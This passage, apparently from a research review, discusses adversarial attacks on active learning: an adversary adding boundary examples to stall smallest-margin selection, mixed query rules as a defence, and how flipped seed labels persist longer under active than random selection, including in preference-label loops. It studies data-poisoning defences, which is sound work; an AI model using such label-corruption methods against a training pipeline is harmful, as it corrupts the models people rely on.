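Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested a simple defence against an adversary who disrupts active learning without flipping labels. The classifier started with ten correct labels. In every round, the adversary added an example to the unlabelled pool, choosing the point exactly on the classifier's current boundary that was expected to help the classifier least. Smallest-margin selection would pick this example because it lay on the boundary, and the labeller then labelled it truthfully.

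The defence was to use smallest margin only part of the time. With probability $p$, the learner instead picked the example expected to improve its predictions most, a rule called maximum expected utility. Miller and colleagues tested values of $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and compared these mixtures with random selection and with each rule alone, averaging over ten runs.

On simulated data with two features, the attack reduced the accuracy of pure smallest-margin selection for about 15 queries. The classifier then recovered even though the attack continued. Once the boundary was nearly right, correctly labelled examples close to it may have helped the classifier. On images of the digits 5 and 6, with 784 features, the attack delayed learning for much longer. Smallest margin was the best selection rule without the attack and the worst with it.

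The mixtures resisted the attack better as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and they all performed about equally well without the attack. Maximum expected utility alone led to a worse final boundary, partly because it drew too many examples from one class. Random selection withstood the attack but did worse than the mixtures on the simulated data and worse than smallest margin on clean digits.

False labels would probably make the damage last longer, as Miller and colleagues note. Their attack also depends on smallest-margin selection choosing the adversary's new examples, whereas an adversary who flips seed labels does the damage before the mixture starts. Other queries can then help only if they reach the corrupted comparisons.

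In the earlier example, reversing three flips took about 1,730 labels on average when a tenth of the queries were random. By the recovery formula, it would take about 690 labels if a quarter were random and about 230 if three quarters were. These figures are an illustration, and Miller and colleagues' mixtures used maximum expected utility instead of random queries.

### More false labels, more harm per label, or different queries

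False labels could hurt an active learner more than one that picks its queries at random because the active learner collects more of them, because each one does more harm, or because they affect what it asks next. Of these experiments, only Uy's tries to separate the number of false labels from the harm each one does. Its control matches only the average number of false labels at the end, so they could still arrive earlier in one condition than in the other. Moving the false labels to different examples also changes the fitted model and its later queries, so any difference at 120 labels combines the labels' direct harm with their effect on selection.

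The problem is worse in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*. A false label there changes the model and therefore the entropy of the remaining examples, and that entropy determines which later labels will be false. Nobody knows which labels in Anthropic's data are wrong. When Oh and colleagues replaced one judge with another, they changed how many labels were wrong, which ones were wrong, and every later version of the policy.

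A cleaner experiment would start one loop from uncorrupted seed labels and another from flipped ones, then continue each loop once with active selection and once with random selection, using only uncorrupted labels from then on. In the two-pair example, suppose each loop collects 20 more labels after its three seed labels on pair 1. Smallest-margin selection typically uses all 20 on pair 2, while random selection uses ten on each pair, and seven of the ten on pair 1 favour A. The table gives illustrative values for the model's probability that A wins. The true value is 0.73.

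| Selection after the seed labels | Three honest seed labels | Three flipped seed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The flipped seed labels still shift the prediction by about 0.7 under smallest-margin selection, but by only about 0.2 under random selection. Active selection accounts for the difference of about 0.5.

Comparing the queries of the two smallest-margin loops would miss this effect. Three flipped labels leave pair 1 as far from a tie as three honest ones do, so both loops select the same 20 queries, even though the loop that started with flipped labels needed different ones.
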